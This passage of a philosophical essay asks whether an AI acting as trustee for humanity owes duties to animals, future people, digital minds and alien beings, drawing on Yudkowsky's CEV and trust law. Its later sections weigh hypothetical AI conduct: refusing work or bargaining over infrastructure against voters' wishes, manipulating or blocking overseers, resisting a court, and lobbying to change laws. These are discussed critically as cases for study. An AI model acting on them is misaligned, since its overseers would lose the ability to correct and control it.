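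The duty also binds the company, not its models. In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), restated the mission of ensuring that highly capable AI benefits all of humanity but did not mention a fiduciary duty.

Humanity is an unusual beneficiary. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, argues that developers can owe fiduciary duties to people who use their AI assistants over a long period. A developer that designs an assistant to seem to be on the user's side has undertaken to act for her, and she relies on it. On this account, fiduciaries owe their duties to specific people, such as someone who has confided in an AI companion for six months. The account does not cover a herder who has never heard of OpenAI, because he has not relied on it.

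A charity is a closer model than a private trust, which normally needs beneficiaries whom a court can identify. A charitable trust can serve the public at large, and a public official can enforce it. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, part of a campaign against OpenAI's plans to restructure, applies this idea to OpenAI. It cites the charitable purpose in the company's articles of incorporation, to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and treats the public as the beneficiaries whom state attorneys general should protect.

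The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed an AI that would itself act for humanity. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his instructions without helping him. Yudkowsky's AI would try to work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up further together.

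The AI would act where these improved wishes agree. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak, confused preference held by 60%. The AI would need less agreement to prevent something than to make it happen.

Such an AI would be part agent and part trustee. Like an agent, it would aim to do what its principals want. But they couldn't call off a decision, as the landowner could with her broker, because the AI would follow the wishes they would have rather than the ones they express. Yudkowsky hoped that people would eventually become wise enough to vote directly.

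### Whose wishes count

Arbital's later account, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, describes Yudkowsky's proposal as too difficult for anyone's first powerful AI. It also explains why the AI should consult every living human and nobody else.

This AI could benefit an animal without consulting it, just as a trust can benefit a baby who gives the trustee no instructions. If better-informed people would want pigs to have better lives, the AI would try to improve pigs' lives.

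Yudkowsky gives several reasons for not consulting mammals directly. People could be wrong to think that mammals matter in their own right, and if they are right, their improved wishes will reflect this anyway. Animals might also want terrible things. Finally, he thinks people who care about animals should have to use up some of their own influence to protect them, because other people may think it unfair to build that protection in from the start.

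He recognises that the risks of error and of terrible wishes would equally justify the programmers in consulting only themselves. His case therefore depends on fairness to people who might otherwise fight over the AI. Animals aren't paying for the project, can't block it and won't get angry about being left out.

But babies and tribes that have never heard of AI won't either, yet Yudkowsky would consult them. He answers that ignoring powerless living people is worse than ignoring powerless dead ones, that the living will have to live in the future the AI shapes, and that their relatives might take offence. He also wants a simple boundary around who is consulted. Pigs will have to live in that future too. His reasons are good ones for a truce among humans, but they don't show that beings outside it have no claims of their own.

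Yudkowsky expects animals to do fairly well anyway. Once a superintelligence could meet everyone's needs, few people would gain much from hurting animals, so a small minority who cared strongly could prevail. *CEV: A Utilitarian Critique* is less optimistic that the AI would deal with the suffering of wild animals or of minds inside computer simulations. Many people, for example, love wild forests but rarely think about the parasites in them.

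He also considers a much worse possibility, that 90% of people would, even on reflection, be happy to own artificial people as slaves. In 2004 he was reluctant to block this outcome in advance, because programmers who adjusted the result to suit themselves would be taking over the world. The Arbital account adds a single yes-or-no vote on the outcome as a check, decided by the improved wishes of the people who contributed to the project. If the vote was no, the AI would start again, leaving out any part of a person's wishes that would ignore other people's welfare if given unchecked power. If the vote on the new outcome was also no, the AI would shut down.

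The artificial people would still depend on somebody else's conscience, like the badly treated factory workers under Megarry's approach to pension investments.

### People who do not exist yet

People who have not been born yet can be beneficiaries, as unborn grandchildren often are in family trusts, even though nobody can ask them what they want. If someone leaves a house in trust for all her grandchildren, including any born later, the trustee may not let it fall into disrepair to pay for the living grandchildren's holidays. Wildlife for All, an American advocacy group, thinks a government holding wildlife in trust must also treat current and future beneficiaries equally.

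"Humanity" can easily include future people, since they will also be human. Yudkowsky would consult only people alive today, but he values the trillions of lives that may come later and expects people alive today to care about them too.

It is harder to say how large a share future people should get. If they outnumber the living by a thousand to one, giving everyone's interests the same weight could leave very little for anyone alive today. Trust law requires a trustee to be impartial between beneficiaries, but it doesn't require her to weight each group of beneficiaries by its size.

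It is also unclear who counts as a beneficiary. If people could one day copy their minds into computers, somebody would have to decide whether the copies were part of humanity. The people who write an AI's goals would need to define "humanity" at least as carefully as a grandmother who specifies in her will whether "grandchildren" includes adopted ones.

### Animals

An AI that served humanity within the law would have to obey laws against animal cruelty. But those laws have large gaps, and animals can't enforce them. In 2022 an Oregon appeals court rejected a lawsuit brought in the name of a horse called Justice, whose former owner had neglected him. *The Civil Implications of Animal Welfare Statutes*, which discusses the case, suggests that the law could treat animal ownership as a kind of trust. A later owner might then have a fiduciary duty to represent the animal in court.

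Gaps in legal protection matter more than the lack of a plaintiff. American federal law on humane slaughter protects cattle and pigs but not chickens, so a law-following AI could slaughter chickens by methods it could not use on cattle. Babcock (2026), in *Private Functional Wildlife Trusts*, considers it a mistake to manage wild animals for the public's benefit, as happens under public wildlife law, and proposes private trusts with the animals themselves as beneficiaries.

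The no-greater-authority argument can rule out acts that the law allows. If it's wrong for a farmer to keep hens in tiny cages, humanity can't give an AI the right to do it on the farmer's behalf, even where the cages are legal. But if the farmer does nothing wrong, neither does the AI. Under this argument, the AI inherits whatever moral limits humans have, so people who disagree about eating meat will disagree about what the AI may do.

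It also leaves a problem of scale. Perhaps each of a million families may clear some woodland to build a house, but that doesn't settle whether anyone may clear all the plots. An AI acting for all the families could clear every wood in a region and wipe out a species, just as the hundred households could put a boy in hospital by burning leaves on the same evening.

Some people think humans are permitted to favour their own species, much as parents are permitted to favour their own children. An AI isn't human, so to favour humans it would have to inherit that permission or have its own duty to the people it serves, as a swimmer would have a duty to a child if the father had hired her to protect him. But a duty to rescue humans first would not permit the AI to injure animals for small human gains.

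On the power-based theory, the AI might also be a trustee for the animals. Fox-Decent and Criddle apply their account to "statelike actors" as well as states, and an AI that ran the world's farms, rivers and fisheries could qualify as one. Other philosophers have extended the idea beyond government. Claassen, for instance, argues that property owners have fiduciary duties to non-owners when the terms of their dealings risk exploiting the non-owners.

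However, Fox-Decent and Criddle's account protects beings who can choose their own purposes, an idea it takes from Kant. *A direct Kantian duty to animals* explains that Kant thought we could owe direct duties only to beings with reason. On his view, a man who beats his dog does wrong, but he doesn't violate a duty to the dog. If that is right, an AI could have complete power over dogs without being their trustee.

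Sebo (2005), in *A Critique of the Kantian Theory of Indirect Moral Duties to Animals*, argues that Kant's own principles imply direct duties to animals. If only a person's rational side matters in itself, much of what people do to one another affects nothing that matters in itself. A toothache hurts a philosopher much as it hurts a dog. Anyone who thinks a dentist owes it to the philosopher to stop the pain, and not merely to protect his ability to reason, has some reason to think we owe the dog the same.

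Fox-Decent and Criddle have another reason to be generous to beings that can't choose purposes, because they use parents' authority over small children as a model. A newborn can't choose purposes either. Unlike a dog, she will learn to, but it would be strange if her parents' duty to feed her depended entirely on that.

### Digital minds

A *digital mind* is software that has experiences or interests of its own, if any software does. The law protects digital minds even less than it protects chickens. *Would You Marry Superintelligence?* (2026) notes that current law generally treats AI systems as tools, products or services, not as persons who can own property. A duty to obey the law would probably not stop an AI trustee from creating ten thousand digital workers and making them miserable.

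Whether the no-greater-authority argument applies here depends on what people may do to minds they have made. Creating a child gives her parents no right to enslave her, and it's hard to see why creating an adult mind in a computer would be different. The main uncertainty is whether the software has a mind at all. But a demolition crew that thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that someone is inside a building has to check before knocking it down. *Positive Alignment* (2026) describes growing support for this kind of precaution and suggests that AI may eventually need an ethical framework that covers both animals and digital minds.

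The power-based theory could protect digital minds more than animals, and under Kant's narrow view an AI might have no duties to animals at all. A digital mind might reason and choose its own purposes as well as any human, so it would count even under that view. It would also be completely in the trustee's power, because an AI that controlled the computers could pause it, copy it or rewrite its memories.

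Including digital minds as beneficiaries could reduce everyone else's share of the trust. In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2024) estimates that their number and sophistication may be doubling about every year. If each one had the same claim as a person, humans could soon be a small minority of the beneficiaries, and anyone who wanted a larger share could make copies of himself. On his website, Bostrom says it is increasingly urgent to work out terms on which humans and such minds could live together.

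An AI trustee with interests of its own would also have a conflict of interest in deciding whether to admit digital minds as beneficiaries, because admitting them would make it a beneficiary too. Private trust law strictly limits self-dealing by trustees, even on fair terms, which is a good reason for someone else to make that decision.

### Beings on other planets

Bostrom thinks even a trust for all life on earth might be too narrow. He argues that there is probably a *cosmic host*, meaning whoever has the most influence over the cosmos. It might include distant civilisations, superintelligent machines, gods, or beings running our world as a computer simulation. An AI that cared only about life on earth might be like a person who cares only about himself.

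Bostrom compares humanity to a traveller sharing a sleeping compartment on a train. If everyone else wants the window open, the traveller has some reason to leave it open, even if he is strong enough to force it shut. Bostrom therefore wants any superintelligence to be a "good cosmic citizen" that respects the norms of whoever is already out there. It could still use some resources for its own purposes.

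*What can we say about the cosmic host*, a critique from 2026, lists what this argument assumes. Advanced civilisations must exist, be rational in some sense, be able to coordinate, and have stable preferences about the cosmos at large. Some of those preferences must give humans a reason to follow them, and a superintelligence must be able to discover what they are. The critique also distinguishes norms from domination, where a stronger party imposes its rule. Obeying a powerful alien may be prudent, but the alien's power alone doesn't make obedience right.

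A more modest conclusion, which needs far fewer assumptions, is that an AI may not take an inhabited planet for humans if humans may not take it themselves. No court recognises the inhabitants' rights. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 requires states to avoid harmfully contaminating other worlds, but they owe this duty to other states. The power-based theory would not protect the inhabitants while they were beyond the AI's reach, but it might once the AI landed a probe and began giving them orders.

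Yudkowsky would not consult beings elsewhere in the universe either, partly because their wishes might be as alien as a parasitic wasp's, and partly because they aren't here to object. Their absence means they can't disrupt a truce among humans, but it is a poor reason to take their planet.

Humanity might lose very little by leaving others alone, if one galaxy is enough for nearly everything humans want. Bostrom observes that people would much rather be certain of getting one galaxy than have a 1% chance of getting a hundred.

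### An invented case: solar panels in the desert

Suppose an AI acting for humanity plans to cover a desert with solar panels. The electricity would bring humanity 100 units of benefit, but the panels would destroy the homes of wild animals, who would lose 30 units. If the AI left corridors between the panels, the animals would lose nothing, and humanity would gain 95 units instead of 100. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows how to compare harm to animals with benefits to humans so precisely.

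Under *pure loyalty*, only humanity's benefit counts, so the AI builds without corridors, because humanity gets 100 units that way and 95 with them. It would do the same if corridors reduced humanity's benefit by only one unit and the animals would lose a thousand without them.

*Loyalty within the law* gives the same result unless a law protects the animals. If one does, the AI must leave corridors, even if they were much more expensive.

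Under *low-cost accommodation*, the AI spares non-beneficiaries when humanity would lose little by it. Suppose the AI may give up as many as 10 units on a project of this size. It then leaves the corridors in place, and humanity gets 95. This is more generous than Benvenisti's minimum for governments, which generally requires them to accommodate foreigners only when doing so involves no loss.

*Equal trusteeship* makes the animals beneficiaries too. If the AI gives everyone's gains and losses the same weight, building without corridors is worth 70 (100 minus 30) and building with them is worth 95, so the AI builds with them.

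Low-cost accommodation and equal trusteeship lead to the same conclusion here, but to different conclusions if the corridors cost more. In the table, the first number in each pair is humanity's gain and the second is the effect on the animals.

| Standard | Corridors cost 5 | Corridors cost 20 | Corridors cost 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure loyalty | 100, −30 | 100, −30 | 100, −30 |
| Loyalty within the law, if no law protects the animals | 100, −30 | 100, −30 | 100, −30 |
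| Loyalty within the law, if a law requires corridors | 95, 0 | 80, 0 | 60, 0 |
| Low-cost accommodation, up to 10 units | 95, 0 | 100, −30 | 100, −30 |
| Equal trusteeship | 95, 0 | 80, 0 | 100, −30 |

When corridors cost 40 units, even the equal trustee leaves them out, because the total is 70 without them and 60 with them. One might reasonably object that the animals would lose their homes to give humans cheap electricity. Adding up gains and losses is only one way to be impartial, and another impartial trustee might insist on finding the animals somewhere else to live. If the animals stood to lose 120 units and nothing could prevent the loss, the equal trustee would cancel the project, whereas a purely loyal AI would go ahead.

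The no-greater-authority argument depends on what humans themselves may do to the animals, not on adding up units. If humans would wrong the animals by destroying their homes when they could easily avoid it, the AI must leave the corridors or not build. If this would still be wrong when leaving the corridors meant a loss of 40 units, the AI must accept the larger loss. But for someone who thinks humans may use the desert as they like, the argument adds nothing to loyalty within the law.

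An ordinary trustee would find it hard to justify giving up even 5 units. The trustees in the 1950 land case could not give up £358 for the sake of their honour. An AI that spent humanity's resources on lizards would need authority from either the terms of its appointment or a duty that humanity itself owes to the lizards.

### No settlor and no successor

The terms of a trust normally come from a settlor, who owns the property she puts into it. A grandmother can decide that her savings will go to her grandson's education because she owns them. Nobody owns humanity's future, so a company that built an AI to look after it would be setting the terms of a trust over something the company does not own.

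Yudkowsky tries to solve this by having the AI take its terms from humanity. He imagines ancient Greeks programming an AI with their values, which would have included glorious death in battle. An AI that acted on what people would want on reflection could correct its makers' mistakes. But the programmers still choose whom it consults and what counts as reflection, and he accepts that they would also be making a choice by leaving the decision to humanity.

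The lack of a settlor weakens the case for pure loyalty. A family trustee can say she must prefer the grandson because his grandmother chose him. If the developers chose humanity as the only beneficiary, they can't defend that choice by saying a trustee must be loyal to her beneficiaries. They could have included animals, as Babcock's wildlife trusts do, or at least allowed the AI to spend 5 units on corridors. If a public body appointed the AI, people might also expect it to meet something like the higher standard for officers of the court.

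A trustee who objects to her task on grounds of conscience can usually resign, and another trustee takes over, so the beneficiaries still have someone to look after their interests. Today's AI systems are easy enough to replace, and developers do so often. But if one AI ran the hospitals, the power stations and the food supply, and nothing else could do the work, its resignation could be a disaster.

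Yudkowsky wants an orderly shutdown to be possible until the AI is finally set going. After that, he thinks, there must come a time when the programmers no longer have a special role. A shutdown before that time would leave humanity no worse off than if the programmers had never started. Afterwards, people would depend on the AI, and switching it off could harm them badly.

### No court, and a hand in the law

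A trustee who misbehaves can be taken to court, and one who is unsure what to do can ask a court for directions. State attorneys general supervise OpenAI from outside in a similar way. According to Not For Private Gain's *November update*, after the restructuring they kept oversight of the nonprofit's control over the business and of OpenAI's compliance with 20 requirements they had imposed.

Supervising a company is much easier than supervising a superintelligence. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) points out that licences, liability and penalties all depend on someone being able to enforce them. A superintelligence might predict and block attempts to limit it, or manipulate the people whose job was to stop it, so a court might be unable to make it obey an order.

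Yudkowsky considers appointing a *Last Judge*, someone broad-minded who would look at the future the AI intended to create and answer only yes or no. This resembles a court blessing a trustee's decision, since the court also checks the decision without rewriting it. But a court can hear from everyone with an interest in the trust, and its decisions are usually open to appeal. The Last Judge would be one person deciding once, with nobody there to represent the animals. That person might also be looking at a future too strange to understand. Yudkowsky points out that someone from 1800 would have found much of modern America horrifying, including some of its moral progress.

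A powerful AI might also change the law. Suppose its planned slaughterhouse would violate a cruelty statute. It could write excellent arguments for repealing the statute, draft the repeal bill and help sympathetic candidates win elections. It might do all of this legally and without lying. Once the bill passed, it could build the slaughterhouse and still be a law-following AI.

Companies lobby too, but rivals, journalists and voters oppose them, and no company writes most of the arguments on every side. Developers could make the AI follow the law as it stood on a particular date, but it would have to keep following that law's mistakes. An AI with its law fixed in 1800 would have had to respect slavery in much of the world. A better rule might forbid the AI to campaign against laws that protect non-beneficiaries, while leaving people free to change those laws themselves. Even that rule would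 be hard to apply, because an AI that millions of people consult could shift public opinion just by answering their questions.

This is also a weakness of relying on human wishes. If the AI helped shape what people wanted, it could later say it was only serving them.

### Refusing and overruling

The more an AI follows moral limits of its own, the less humanity controls it. Suppose people vote for the solar panels without corridors, and the AI replies that this would wrong the lizards. Many people would ask who had put it in charge. They might be especially worried because the AI could be mistaken. For example, an AI that came to believe bacteria suffer might conclude that nobody should take antibiotics.

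Under agency law, the broker may refuse to lie about the well, but he may not lock the landowner out of her house or sabotage the sale. An AI could likewise refuse to build the panels without stopping people from building them. This would not overrule anyone, because nobody has a right to the AI's help with a wrong. Yudkowsky gives the programmers of his AI a similar rule: "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." They may decline to run it, but they may not adjust the future to suit themselves.

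Yudkowsky also applies the distinction to helping people. If Fred wanted to murder Steve, Yudkowsky would refuse to help, even if Fred still wanted it on reflection. He thinks an AI serving humanity could also properly refuse some things that people coherently wanted. But he calls this only one person's opinion, and it fits awkwardly with his view that nobody should write a list of rights into the AI in advance.

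Refusal leaves people free only if they can manage without the AI. A landowner whose broker refuses to act can sell the land herself. But if every copy of the same AI refuses at once to run the power stations, and nobody else remembers how, the refusal has much the same effect as a command. It becomes even more like a command if the AI attaches conditions, such as offering to run the hospitals only if people close the slaughterhouses. A rule against such bargaining would help, but people might still give up their plans because they expected the AI to refuse.

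Stopping halfway can also be dangerous. A surgeon who discovers a moral objection during an operation can't just stop. An AI already managing a river might flood a town by refusing to open a dam, so it would have to raise its objections early and hand the work over safely.

Refusal also works poorly for the corridors. If the AI refuses to build without them, humanity may lose 100 units because of a disagreement over 5. If it builds them against the voters' wishes, it spends their resources on a purpose they rejected. It could explain the harm, recommend the corridors and leave the decision to the voters, but then the lizards would be protected only if it persuaded them. People could avoid some of these disputes by agreeing beforehand on how much the AI may spend to avoid harming non-beneficiaries.

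The AI's refusal to build the slaughterhouse may not save any chickens, because people can build it themselves or find a less scrupulous AI. The chickens would be better off if the AI intervened, but an AI that used force whenever it thought humans were wronging another being would no longer be humanity's trustee in any sense people had accepted.
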